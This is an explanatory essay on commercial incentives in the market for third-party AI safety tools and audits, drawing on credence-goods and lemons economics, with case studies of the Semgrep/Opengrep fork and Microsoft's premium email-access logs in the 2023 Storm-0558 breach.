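# Commercial incentives in the market for third-party AI safety tools and audits

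## What is sold, who pays, and why buyers cannot easily judge quality

Companies and nonprofits sell or give away products that are supposed to make AI systems safer or show that they are already safe. These suppliers are third parties, meaning they neither built nor operate the systems they test, protect or certify. Their customers usually have no good way to tell how well a product works, even after using it for years. That difficulty affects which methods suppliers share and which ones outsiders can check.

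### Products and customers

Much of what is sold is software. A red-teaming tool tests an AI system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. It might send a customer-service chatbot several thousand hostile prompts and count how often the chatbot reveals private data. A guardrail screens a model's inputs and outputs while people are using the system, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful, such as a command hidden in a web page that tells the model to ignore its owner (a "prompt injection"). Monitoring software records what the system does and alerts someone when the record looks wrong. Forrester's 2025 market analysis, *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, also lists model scanners and closed test environments for AI agents. It reports that eight established vendors spent more than $2.0 billion on start-ups in this field within 18 months.

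Other suppliers offer people's time and judgement. In a consulting engagement, specialists spend days or weeks attacking or reviewing a client's system, then give the client a report. An audit checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, and the auditor should be independent of the company. A certificate is a short public statement that the company passed the audit, generally without the reasons. Evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test AI models or review a developer's safety work and report what they find.

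The depth of this work varies widely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four assurance levels for audits of the most capable AI systems. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the top level, the auditor could rule out serious deception. They put the best current practice at level one.

AI developers buy testing to find faults before release and to have evidence that they tested. Companies that deploy models built by others buy guardrails and monitoring, and they want certificates from their suppliers because few of them could examine a leading model themselves. Regulators and insurers mainly use the test results rather than buy the tools. An insurer needs figures on how often and how badly systems fail before it can price a policy, and Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harm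 altogether. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, so the increase in auditing they argue for would bring their own organisations more work. The organisation that pays for a test is therefore often different from those that rely on it.

### Four ways to earn money

Under an open-core model, the basic software is open source, so anyone may read, run and change it, and the company sells additional features, rules or services. Sharing the core attracts users who would not have spoken to a salesperson. They report bugs, write extensions and sometimes persuade their employers to buy the paid version. But the company cannot charge for what it gives away, and a competitor can fork the program by copying the code and developing it independently. The company therefore has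 an ongoing incentive to keep its best detection rules in the paid part, and to move the boundary between free and paid when revenue is lower than expected.

A premium tier is a more expensive version of a product, with features missing from the cheaper or free one. The seller need not publish any of its code. It publishes just enough about the premium features to make people want them, and earns the extra money by withholding them from everyone else. This is harmless when the missing feature is a convenience, but less so when customers on the cheaper version need it to detect a break-in.

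Consultants can publish much of their method without losing much business, since clients pay for people who know how to apply it and a well-known paper is cheap advertising. They gain an edge over rival firms by keeping private the attacks that worked on earlier clients. Confidentiality clauses often prevent them from publishing these anyway.

Foundations or governments pay for grant-funded work, which is usually free to users. The funder is largely paying for publication, and a widely used free tool helps its makers win the next grant. But grant-funded evaluators also have reasons to withhold information, because their test questions lose value once they leak and their access to unreleased models may depend on a developer's goodwill.

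Nobody seems to have measured how much each model affects what suppliers share. The nearest evidence is in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI, with data up to September 2023. Of these, 77.9% were free and open source, though that figure surely overstates the openness of the field because the catalogue could include only publicly listed tools. Of the tools that auditors use to gather evidence on their own, such as programs that collect a website's output, 73.8% were open source, and for-profit companies had built 19%. Of the tools through which an AI system's operator grants controlled access, 25% were open source, and for-profit companies had built 75%. The second group contained only twelve tools, so a few more could change its percentages substantially, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies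 prefer to control access to their systems.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers can judge clothes before paying and wine after opening the bottle. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two senses in which economists have since used it. In the first, a car owner can see that a repaired car runs but never learns whether it needed so large a repair. In the second, the customer cannot tell what they received, such as whether the tuna they bought was caught without harming dolphins.

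Safety tools are mostly credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot easily judge their quality even after using them. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) also classifies computer security products as credence goods, on the grounds that buyers cannot observe effectiveness until after purchase. That explanation fits wine, which buyers can judge once they drink it, better than it fits a guardrail.

A working safeguard and a useless one can both go long periods without an incident, so a buyer learns little from such a period. As an invented example, suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of facing a serious attack, a good guardrail stops nine attacks in ten, and a worthless one stops none. The company starts out thinking that its guardrail is equally likely to be good or worthless. The chance of a year without harm is 99.5% with the good guardrail and 95% with the worthless one. By Bayes'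 rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, one quiet year should raise the company's confidence that its guardrail is good from 50% to about 51%. Ten quiet years in a row would raise it only to about 61%.

Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that the company would notice an attack. A guardrail that fails to detect an attack will not log it as one. Buyers also can't easily pool their experience. Most firms don't disclose incidents unless the law requires it, according to teaching slides on security economics from CyBOK (2024), a project that compiles basic knowledge about cybersecurity.

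Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, made the general argument that a break-in proves a system insecure, but no observation can prove it secure, because the failure may still come. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not refute the claim that the password is unsafe. This asymmetry helps sellers, because each new attack is a reason to buy another safeguard, while no number of years without incident can show that an existing one was unnecessary. Safeguards therefore accumulate, and nobody has a sound way to rank them.

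Buyers can do better by asking a narrower question, such as whether a guardrail blocks 95% of a particular list of attacks. A test can settle that, but not whether the list resembles what attackers will try next year. Herley similarly distinguishes meeting stated security goals, which people can observe, from avoiding bad outcomes, which they can't. Most red-teaming reports and audits measure performance against stated goals, but many customers probably take the results as evidence that the product will prevent bad outcomes.

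### The lemons argument

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what can happen to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers do not. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

Take a market for guardrails in which half the products are good. A good guardrail costs its maker 60 and is worth 100 to a buyer. A bad one costs 10 and is worth 0. If buyers could tell them apart, good guardrails would sell for something between 60 and 100, each sale would leave buyer and seller 40 better off between them, and nobody would buy the bad ones. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer no more than the average value:

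0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

At that price, the maker of a good guardrail would lose 10 on every sale, so it leaves the market. The maker of a bad one earns 40 and stays. Once buyers realise that only bad products remain, they offer nothing, and the bad makers, who need at least 10, leave too. The gain of 40 from each good guardrail is lost, even though some people could still make one and others would still pay for it.

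Whether the market collapses depends on the share of guardrails that are good. If 70% are good, buyers offer 70 and the good makers can stay, earning 10 on each sale. They break even when the share is 60%. But at a price of 70, the bad makers earn 60 on each sale. If one of 100 equal-sized makers switches from good to bad, it saves 50 on every unit, while the price that all of them receive falls by 1. Akerlof observed that the returns to quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers and hardly at all to the seller who paid for it.

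In his own example, no cars sell at any price. Owners' valuations of their cars are evenly spread from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car 1.5 times as much as its owner does. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay p.

Security markets have not vanished, possibly because some customers care more about having bought a product than about whether it protects them. A company that only needs to tell a client that it has a guardrail might pay 20 for any product. At that price, good makers stay out of the market while bad ones earn 10 a sale indefinitely. Some testimony supports the idea that incentives are weak in this way. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is failing due to ineffective technology* reported that a 2020 study by a group called Debate Security, drawing on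 more than 100 interviews, concluded that vendors lack incentives to make security products more effective. techUK's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Report* (2020) notes that the study was co-published by Garrison Technology, itself a security vendor.

Some practitioners reject the comparison with used cars. Venture in Security's *Cybersecurity is not a market for lemons* disputes the idea that vendors know far more than their customers, and calls the trade a market for silver bullets. The objection partly holds for AI guardrails, because Herley's argument applies to makers as much as to customers, and neither can observe that a product will stop an attack nobody has invented yet. But makers do know about their own failed test runs and how they chose the tests they advertise. Where makers also don't know how well a product works, paying someone to find out will help more than requiring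 makers to disclose what they know.

### What might repair such a market

Akerlof named guarantees, brand names and licensing as institutions that arise to counter uncertainty about quality. Security vendors have tried guarantees. Woods, who also works for the cyber insurer Coalition, found fourteen vendors that had promised since 2014 to pay customers if the product failed to stop an incident. In theory, such warranties distinguish good products from bad ones, because a seller of bad products would have to pay out more often. In a sample of 13,600 customer ratings, products with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of five, compared with 4.46 for the others. But ratings measure satisfaction, and customers can be satisfied with a product that does nothing. The warranties were also narrow. Woods and Moore (2020), in *Cyber warranties*, concluded from an earlier set of fifteen that they transferred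 little risk, though the exclusions forced vendors to disclose what their products could not do.

Laboratory evidence is more favourable to liability. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people play sellers and customers in a market for credence goods. Requiring sellers to supply adequate quality made the market much more efficient. Letting customers verify what they had received had at best a minor effect, and letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices but did not improve efficiency when sellers could supply too little. These results suggest that reviews and competition may not ensure quality in the AI safety market. However, the experiment's rules enforced liability perfectly, and customers could see whether their problem had been solved. Woods points out that after a real breach, investigators often cannot isolate a single cause.

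Partial information can also help. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, asked 330 people to make predictions, either alone or by handing each one to an AI system picked from a pool of ten. Without labels, participants hardly adjusted to the number of bad systems in the pool. Other participants saw an accuracy label that exposed only two-thirds of the bad systems. They earned about 36 coins more per task than those without labels, out of a possible 300, when three systems in ten were bad, and 24 more when six were. With nine bad systems in ten, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants learned after every choice whether the prediction was right. Buyers of guardrails don't get that feedback, so the experiment may well overstate how well they would do.

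Audits and certificates are meant to supply such labels. Brundage and colleagues argue that without them, careful AI developers bear higher costs while careless ones make similar claims for less, which is the problem Akerlof described. An audit is also a credence good, though, because outsiders can see the certificate but not how carefully the auditor worked. Under the client-pays model, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor.

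### Openness and secrecy

Open methods let outsiders find mistakes and save people from building the same thing twice. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people who do or support AI audits and found that they often adapted existing tools or built their own from scratch. Openness also matters for independence. One auditor complained that those who get access from companies are "usually the people who are willing to say nice things".

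There are equally practical reasons for secrecy. Once an evaluator publishes a test question, it can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well from memory rather than ability. Similarly, a guardrail vendor can tune its product to a published list of attacks without making it any better against others. Some findings would also help attackers, who could use a list of prompts that defeat a guardrail until the vendor fixes the fault. Developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse their models to make chemical or biological weapons.

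These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because a method has several parts. An evaluator can publish its procedure, scoring rules and a few sample questions, keep the other questions private, and release damaging results once the problems are fixed. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding information for security or commercial reasons, and a company that keeps its test set private may well have both.

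It also matters who withholds the information. Buck, a LessWrong writer who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes facts that the developer withholds from facts that the assessor withholds. When METR or Britain's AI Security Institute tests a model for dangerous abilities, the assessor withholds details. When METR reviewed a report by the AI developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, the conclusions rested partly on Anthropic's private information.

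### Three questions

Three questions bring out the differences between one arrangement and another, whether the product is a code scanner or a signed certificate.

Who pays? The answer covers the source of the money and also whether the payer can take it elsewhere after an unwelcome result.

Someone with no stake in the outcome might be able to read the code, rerun the test or examine the evidence, but these are separate abilities. Buck distinguishes producing facts from reviewing evidence that others have produced. A reviewer may find a company's reasoning sound without being able to repeat any of its experiments.

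Publication rights are the contract terms that set what an evaluator may publish, when it may publish, and who can remove material. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

An evaluator's source of funding does not by itself determine what it can publish. An evaluator funded entirely by grants may still need a developer's permission to publish, while a company funded by subscriptions can publish its whole test method.

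## Semgrep and Opengrep: when an open-source security scanner moves features behind payment

Semgrep is a program that searches source code for security flaws. Its maker, Semgrep Inc., gives away a basic version and sells a fuller one. In December 2024 the company moved several features out of the free version and tightened the licence on its detection rules. Six weeks later a group of competitors launched Opengrep, a fork of the free code. AI testing tools such as Promptfoo also pair open code with a paid product, so similar disputes could arise there.

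### An engine and its rules

Semgrep does static application security testing, which means reading code without running it, so that developers can find mistakes before release. It consists of an engine and a set of rules. The engine works out the grammatical structure of code in more than 30 programming languages and searches it for patterns. The rules are short text files that describe those patterns, and the engine can't find anything without them.

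Opengrep's documentation gives a simple example of a rule that finds calls to `unwrap` in Rust. Calling `unwrap` on the result of an operation crashes the program if the operation failed. The rule consists of the pattern `$VAR.unwrap()`, the name of the language, a severity level and a warning message. `$VAR` is a metavariable, a placeholder that matches any piece of code. Given a program that tries to divide 10 by 0 and unwraps the result, the engine reports the line that calls `unwrap`.

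Other rules rely on taint analysis, which traces untrusted data through a program. Each rule lists sources where such data enters (such as a web form), sinks where it can do damage (such as a database query) and steps that make it safe. If the engine finds a path from a source to a sink without one of those steps, it raises an alert. A basic engine follows data only within one function. A better one follows it between functions in the same file, and the best also follow it between files. Tracking data between files matters because large programs often receive input in one file and use it in another.

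The engine had an open-source licence, the LGPL 2.1, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the program if they publish the source code of any modified version they distribute. The rules' licence combined the LGPL with the Commons Clause, which forbids selling the rules or a service that depends substantially on them. The usual definition of open source requires freedom to sell, so the rules were not open source even before the dispute.

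### The four changes of December 2024

Semgrep (2024) announced the changes on Friday, December 13. The company renamed its free product from "Semgrep OSS" (for open-source software) to "Semgrep Community Edition". More than 125 users had answered a survey about the name, and 74% of the votes went to the new one.

The company also put its rules under a new licence, which lets people use them for free for their own internal business purposes but not distribute them or offer them to others as a service. The licence covered both the rules Semgrep's staff had written and those outsiders had contributed to its public repositories. Other vendors had until January 31, 2025 to remove the rules from their products.

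The third change limited certain fields in the scanner's results files to logged-in users, starting with version 1.100.0, according to Semgrep's release notes. The most contested field was the fingerprint, an identifier for an alert that stays the same from one scan to the next. A company may scan its code many times a day, and fingerprints let its other software match a new alert to one a developer has already dismissed. Without them, someone has to build another way to do this.

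Finally, Semgrep moved the few remaining experimental features to its commercial engine. It described them as mostly for its own use during early development.

Semgrep now offers its commercial platform free to teams with up to ten contributors and ten private repositories, so not everyone who logs in has to pay. But a free account doesn't give anyone the right to fork the commercial engine.

### What each side said

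Opengrep's founders announced the fork on January 23, 2025. In their manifesto, they said more than ten organisations backed it and named nine: Aikido Security, Arnica, Amplify, Endor Labs, Jit, Kodem, Legit, Mobb and Orca Security. Most of these companies sell products that compete with Semgrep's. The founders complained that Semgrep had put community-contributed rules under a restrictive licence and removed features that the community had helped develop. They promised an engine with no features held back, decisions on contributions that did not depend on any one company's interests, and an eventual move to a foundation.

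They also argued that developers who have seen one company change its terms will hesitate before contributing to another's project. The manifesto cited two earlier forks, OpenSearch and OpenTofu, which outsiders had started after Elastic and HashiCorp restricted their licences. It wrongly stated that Semgrep had changed the engine's licence, which remained the LGPL 2.1. SecurityWeek's *Endor Labs and Allies Launch Opengrep, Reviving True OSS for SAST* reported that new community rules were restricted to the commercial product, but in fact anyone could still run them internally for free.

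Semgrep's co-founder Luke O'Malley replied the next day. He wrote that a small number of companies had been distributing the rules in violation of the Commons Clause (quoted in Codacy's *Opengrep vs. Semgrep*, 2025). Codacy, which also sells code-scanning products, noted that Aikido, Arnica and Jit had all apparently used Semgrep to provide scanning, and presumed that they used its rules too. That doesn't establish that any of them broke the licence, because they might have had a commercial agreement with Semgrep for the rules, as Codacy did.

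InfoQ's *Opengrep Forks Semgrep to Liberate Rulesets After License Change* reports that O'Malley also told users the changes should not affect them if they weren't "bundling and reselling" Semgrep. He understated the effect. The new licence bars all distribution, including bundling the rules with a free tool, and the missing output fields affected companies that only scanned their own code. *Opengrep Emerges as Open Source Alternative Amid Semgrep Licensing Controversy* (Gooding, 2025) quotes James Berthoty, founder of the analysis firm Latio Tech, who wrote that losing these fields made free internal use "virtually impossible". That seems too strong, since a company could still run the scanner and build its own tracking, but the extra work would be considerable.

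In a statement that Gooding quotes, Semgrep frankly explained that it moved the fingerprint because the field was unnecessary for an engine "but useful for competitor triage platforms", meaning products that help customers sort through alerts. It gave no security reason, and publishing a fingerprint does not help an attacker, so Semgrep withheld it for commercial reasons alone. The company did have a real commercial problem, because it was paying to develop an engine that rivals could build into products competing for the same customers.

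Several outsiders criticized the fork. Mark Curphey, writing on the site of the security company Crash Override, called it opportunistic and defended charging for extra features around a free scanner. Martin Torp, co-founder of another scanning company, Coana, said most of the sponsors had not "contributed a single line of code", according to The Stack's *Semgrep “rug pull” triggers fork storm*. Aikido's Madeline Lawrence replied that the company already had two full-time developers working on Opengrep. Lawrence said Aikido had first forked Semgrep for internal use, then decided to keep the work open and invite others.

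Opengrep's backers clearly had a commercial motive. In *Launching Opengrep*, Aikido's chief executive, Delbare, wrote that the companies wanted to "commoditize" this kind of testing and concentrate on finding and fixing flaws automatically. Codacy made the same point, writing that scanners already report more flaws than customers can fix, so the money is in sorting and managing the results. A free scanner benefits companies that sell this sorting, but not a company that has to pay for the scanner's development. A self-interested fork can still be useful to people outside the dispute if its backers keep funding it.

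### Both projects in 2026

Opengrep is still being developed. According to Codacy's October 2026 update, it reached version 1.0.0 in March 2025 and released version 1.31.0 on October 15, 2026. In *One year of Opengrep*, Mostrous, one of the project's three core maintainers, counted 43 releases and 21 contributors in the first year. Seventeen of the contributors were outsiders, but they submitted only 29 of the project's 318 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), so the core team still does nearly all the work. Mostrous attributed this partly to the difficulty of the code, which is about 200,000 lines of OCaml, an uncommon language.

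Semgrep has kept developing its free engine too. It released five versions of the Community Edition in April 2026 (Semgrep, 2026), and version 1.172.0 came out on July 28 (*pypi semgrep 1.172.0*, 2026). The company also raised $100 million in February 2025, the month after the fork, according to the investor-research site Sacra, though investors may have agreed to much of it earlier.

The two free engines now differ mainly in how far they trace data and whether they come with rules.

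| | Semgrep Community Edition | Opengrep | Semgrep's commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces data between functions in one file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Traces data between files | No | Not in its first year | Yes |
| Fingerprints in results | Not without logging in | Yes | Yes |
| Rules supplied | More than 2,800, for internal use | None of its own | Community rules plus paid "Pro" rules |
| Who may build the engine into a product | Anyone, under the LGPL | Anyone, under the LGPL | Only with Semgrep's agreement |

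Opengrep has restored the fingerprint and added tracing between functions, which Semgrep offers only in its commercial product. It also added support for more languages, including Visual Basic, and removed the software's automatic usage reports. In a test on the open-source program ComfyUI, Mostrous reported 25 findings from Opengrep and 5 from Semgrep's free engine. These are alerts rather than confirmed flaws, and Opengrep's maintainers ran the test. But anyone can repeat it because both engines are free and ComfyUI's code is public, whereas buyers of closed guardrails usually can't run a similar test.

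Competition may have improved Semgrep's free version as well. Opengrep introduced native Windows support and a faster way of using several processor cores, and Semgrep now provides both in the Community Edition. Mostrous wrote that Semgrep "has since followed", but the company could have been planning them anyway. Semgrep still charges for tracing between functions.

The fork has delivered less on governance and rules. At the launch, the backers said they would eventually transfer Opengrep to a foundation or nonprofit, according to CyberScoop's *Open-source security spat leads companies to join forces for new tool*. A year later, Mostrous described Opengrep as a project its maintainers ran in public and didn't mention a foundation. The manifesto also promised accessible rules, but users have to find or write their own. They can run Semgrep's rules on Opengrep internally, but a vendor can't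 include those rules in a product it sells.

Opengrep's maintainers also made a security mistake by failing to reserve the project's name on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. Combined with a configuration error, this gave a malicious user a way to hijack the package. New projects have to set up their own defences against such attacks, and users who switch depend on a smaller team to do it.

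The fork gave vendors an alternative to Semgrep, and Codacy adopted it despite having a licensing agreement. In January 2025, Codacy argued that giving away security tools was a losing game. In February 2026, it replaced Semgrep with Opengrep and told customers that the switch would preserve their existing patterns, issue history and settings (Codacy, 2026).

### Nessus, Snort and Metasploit

Tenable had faced the same choice twenty years earlier with Nessus, which scans computers and networks for known weaknesses. Renaud Deraison started Nessus as an open-source project in 1998 and later co-founded Tenable to sell products and services around it. In October 2005 Tenable announced that the next version, Nessus 3, would be free of charge but closed-source. Deraison explained that hardly anyone outside the company had helped improve the scanning engine, and that competitors were selling appliances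 that ran Tenable's code, a complaint much like Semgrep's about its own rivals.

Developers forked the last open version of Nessus to create OpenVAS, and the German company Greenbone, founded in 2008, took over most of its development. Such a scanner needs a steady supply of new tests because researchers keep finding new weaknesses. Greenbone pays people to write these tests and sells a fuller feed than the free one, which leaves out many checks for products used mainly by large businesses. The fork kept an open scanner available for two decades, but Greenbone ended up charging for the newest and most specialised tests, as Tenable did.

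Snort's engine, which watches network traffic for signs of attack, stayed open source. But in March 2005 its owner, Sourcefire, began giving new official rules to paying subscribers at once and to registered users five days later. Sourcefire later lengthened the delay to 30 days, and Cisco kept it after buying the company in 2013. Subscriptions helped pay for the team that wrote and tested the rules.

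One advantage of a delay over Semgrep's paid rules is that outsiders can eventually use and examine everything. But a rule is often most valuable in its first few weeks, when attackers have learned of a weakness and many organisations haven't yet fixed it. For 30 days, users who don't pay must do without the official rule, write their own or rely on Snort's free community rules. A five-day delay does much less harm than a 30-day one, and Sourcefire was able to lengthen the delay without closing any code.

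Metasploit, a collection of programs for testing whether known attacks work, stayed open source after the security company Rapid7 bought it in October 2009. H. D. Moore, who had started it in 2003, joined Rapid7 and said the purchase would pay for full-time development. Rapid7 kept the main framework under a permissive licence and, from 2010, sold editions with more automation and reporting. Rapid7 already earned money from a vulnerability scanner, and Metasploit depended heavily on attack modules that volunteers contributed. Rapid7 would probably have lost many of those contributions if it had closed the framework.

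In a more recent example, the security company Checkmarx hired the three project leaders of ZAP, a free tool for testing websites, in September 2024. Two years later, Codacy reported that ZAP still had an open-source licence and weekly releases. So a commercial owner doesn't always close a tool. In these few cases, the owners that restricted access were trying to earn money from the engine or rules, while Rapid7 and Checkmarx had other products to sell.

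### What a fork can and cannot rescue

A fork preserves existing code, which gives users some protection if a company raises its prices, neglects the free version or goes out of business. Semgrep could decide what to put in version 1.101, but it could not withdraw the LGPL from the version that Opengrep's founders had copied.

The licence on each part determines how much the competitors can keep using. The Commons Clause had already barred the sale of Semgrep's rules, so the competitors could not legally fork them and carry on selling, even using copies from before December 2024. Rules in other people's repositories keep their own licences. Four days before Semgrep's announcement, *35 more Semgrep rules* (2024) brought the total published by Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, to 115, compared with Semgrep's 2,800.

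Future research is harder to replace. Semgrep employs a team that writes Pro rules for newly discovered flaws, and it lists more than 710 for Python alone. A fork has no right to this work, which did not exist when its founders copied the code. They would have to hire their own researchers, and each of Opengrep's backers has reason to keep the best results for its paying customers. Still, Amplify said at the launch that it had published a library of rules for Opengrep. Mostrous also suggests using AI coding agents to write rules. If the agents do this well, a research team's head start will be worth less, although someone will still have to test the rules.

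A fork also doesn't get the company's private data. Semgrep reports that users agree with its automatic sorting of alerts 95% of the time, measured across more than 6 million findings. Opengrep has no comparable record and can't easily collect one, because it removed automatic usage reports. The private data behind an AI guardrail might be a list of attacks on customers, which would be even more valuable. Without that list, an open copy of the guardrail's code would be less effective than the paid service, and outsiders could not tell by how much.

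A fork also needs people to fix bugs, review contributions and respond to attacks for years. Opengrep had them because Aikido and other funded companies needed a scanner for their own products. Users of a less popular safety tool may have the same legal right to fork it but lack the money to maintain the fork. The threat of a fork therefore restrains a vendor most when the tool is valuable to other businesses.

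It may also lead vendors to share less from the start. A company that has seen competitors build products on Semgrep's engine can keep its own code closed, or release a basic engine and keep the valuable parts private. Codacy observed that two security companies with closed products, Probely and Dazz, had been acquired in late 2024, while Semgrep and others were restricting what they had once given away. If founders conclude that openness mostly helps their rivals, they will release less code that others can fork.

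## Microsoft's paid security logs and the 2023 email breach

A cloud email provider keeps the code on its own computers, so customers can't copy and modify it. They also depend on the provider for any record of who has opened their mail. In 2023, Microsoft sold the most useful of these records only in a premium tier. That May, intruders began reading email at US government agencies and other organisations that used Microsoft's service, and the first victim to notice had paid for that record.

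### What the log contained

An access log lists events in a computer system, usually with the account involved, the time and the program used. It can help the owner notice an intruder or work out afterwards what the intruder saw, but it doesn't keep intruders out.

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, can log a MailItemsAccessed event whenever someone opens messages in a mailbox. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the event. It covers every kind of email program and connection, and includes an identifier for the program. If a mailbox's owner has only ever used Outlook and an unfamiliar program opens 200 messages one night, the log shows an identifier that is unusual for that mailbox, even if the program logged in successfully.

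This was the first log event that Microsoft used to make money from auditing, according to *Time to Review Mailbox Auditing Configurations* (2023), a guide for administrators from Office 365 for IT Pros. In its written answers to Congress, *Questions for Brad Smith* (2021), Microsoft said that cheaper government licences such as G3 (E3 for commercial customers) logged more than 400 kinds of event and kept the records for 90 days. The G5 licence (E5 for commercial customers) added only two kinds, for opening and sending mail, and kept the main records for a year. Congress also asked for the difference in cost, and Microsoft replied that pricing depended on many factors.

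Congress was asking because hackers had broken into at least nine federal agencies in the SolarWinds attack, and agencies without premium logs had trouble tracing them. Nextgov's *Hearing on Hack Prompts Call for Review of Government’s Cloud Procurement* (2021) reported that Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether security was a profit centre. Smith answered that "we are a for profit company" and that everything it did outside philanthropy was meant to earn a return. Langevin said afterwards that basics like logging shouldn't cost extra.

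In April 2021, Microsoft offered federal customers of its government cloud a free one-year trial of the premium tier. That did not satisfy Senator Ron Wyden, who had coined the term "cyber pork" for government spending of this kind, according to Nextgov's *Security Specialists* (2022). Microsoft had therefore heard the objection to paid logs two years before the 2023 breach. Free trials can also help a vendor make later sales. ProPublica investigated a separate offer of free security upgrades to federal agencies and found that it effectively locked them in, because switching to a competitor after the trial would be costly.

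### How the State Department found the intruders

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US body of officials and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents. It attributed the break-in to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group associated with the Chinese government.

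The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had planned to retire in 2021. Exchange Online let in anyone who presented a token, a kind of digital pass, signed with a valid key, so the group could sign its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too. This gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key.

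Storm-0558 used this access selectively, entering mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department had G5 licences, and its security staff had used the MailItemsAccessed log to write their own alert, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual mailbox access. On June 16, 2023, the alert went off several times. It had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft disabled the stolen key on June 24, and its investigation identified the 21 other organisations. CISA and the FBI wrote that they knew of no other log that would have revealed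 the activity.

### What customers on cheaper licences could not see

Microsoft told the Commerce Department about its breach a week after the State Department discovered its own. Microsoft first said that the intruders had taken data on June 21, but later logs showed that they had been in the department's system since June 6. Microsoft switched on premium logging for the department, but this captured only new events. It had never collected logs of earlier events for customers without the premium licence, so Commerce could not buy them afterwards, whereas Snort's non-paying users received the official rules after 30 days. Microsoft shared some data from its internal monitoring, but the Board found that the gaps prevented a complete assessment of the damage.

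British victims had no premium logs either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had difficulty verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity. The security firm Volexity had the same problem with a client on an E3 licence. Volexity's president, Steven Adair, said the firm could find no evidence of the break-in even after Microsoft had reported it, according to SC Media's *Email hack prompts call for Microsoft to make security logs free*.

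These customers had to rely on Microsoft, whose failure had exposed them and whose public statements were not always right. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the key had probably been stolen. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of this explanation and admitted this to the Board in November, but it did not correct the post until March 2024. Mailbox logs would have let victims check for themselves when someone had opened their mail, though they would not have exposed this error.

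How long a provider keeps logs matters too. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), noted that Microsoft was advising customers to examine records back to April 2021. At the time, E3 customers could look back only to June 2023, and E5 customers to September 2022, unless they had made other arrangements.

### The Review Board's view of charging

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It mainly blamed how Microsoft managed its keys and checked tokens. Better customer logs would have exposed the intruders sooner or shown what they took, but would not have kept them out.

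The Board nevertheless wrote of selling detailed logs as part of a paid package that "this course of business should stop." It recommended that cloud providers work with CISA on a minimum standard for logging. Under this standard, any access to a customer's business data, including by the provider itself, should create a record that the customer can see at no extra charge and that the provider keeps for at least six months.

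The Board also heard that few organisations analysed the MailItemsAccessed log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. The State Department's alerts drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. Even with free logs, few of the other victims would probably have discovered the break-in themselves. The logs would have helped after the State Department raised the alarm, because an organisation with no security team can still hire someone to search old records if they exist.

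### Free logs, about a year later

Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on July 11, 2023. Eight days later, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised standard customers detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. Starting in September, Microsoft would also keep their records for 180 days instead of 90. CISA said it had been working with Microsoft on the changes for the previous year, so the breach was not their only cause, although the timing suggests that the breach hastened the decision.

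Microsoft was slow to deliver the changes. The longer retention period applied to records created from October 17, 2023. In February 2024, CISA announced that the expanded logs would be available that month to all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit product, whatever their licence. Other customers waited longer for the email event. In a notice, Microsoft scheduled a preview from March 2024 and the standard release from late June to mid-September. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024) called the progress "glacial" and noted that Microsoft would not add the new events to mailboxes whose audit settings an administrator had customised. Those administrators had to add the events themselves, and any who missed the notice may have gone on without the log. In January 2025, CISA published a guide to using the new records.

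The premium tier still has advantages, according to documentation from Microsoft.

| | Standard tier before the change | Standard tier after it | Premium tier after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records when someone opens email | No | Yes | Yes |
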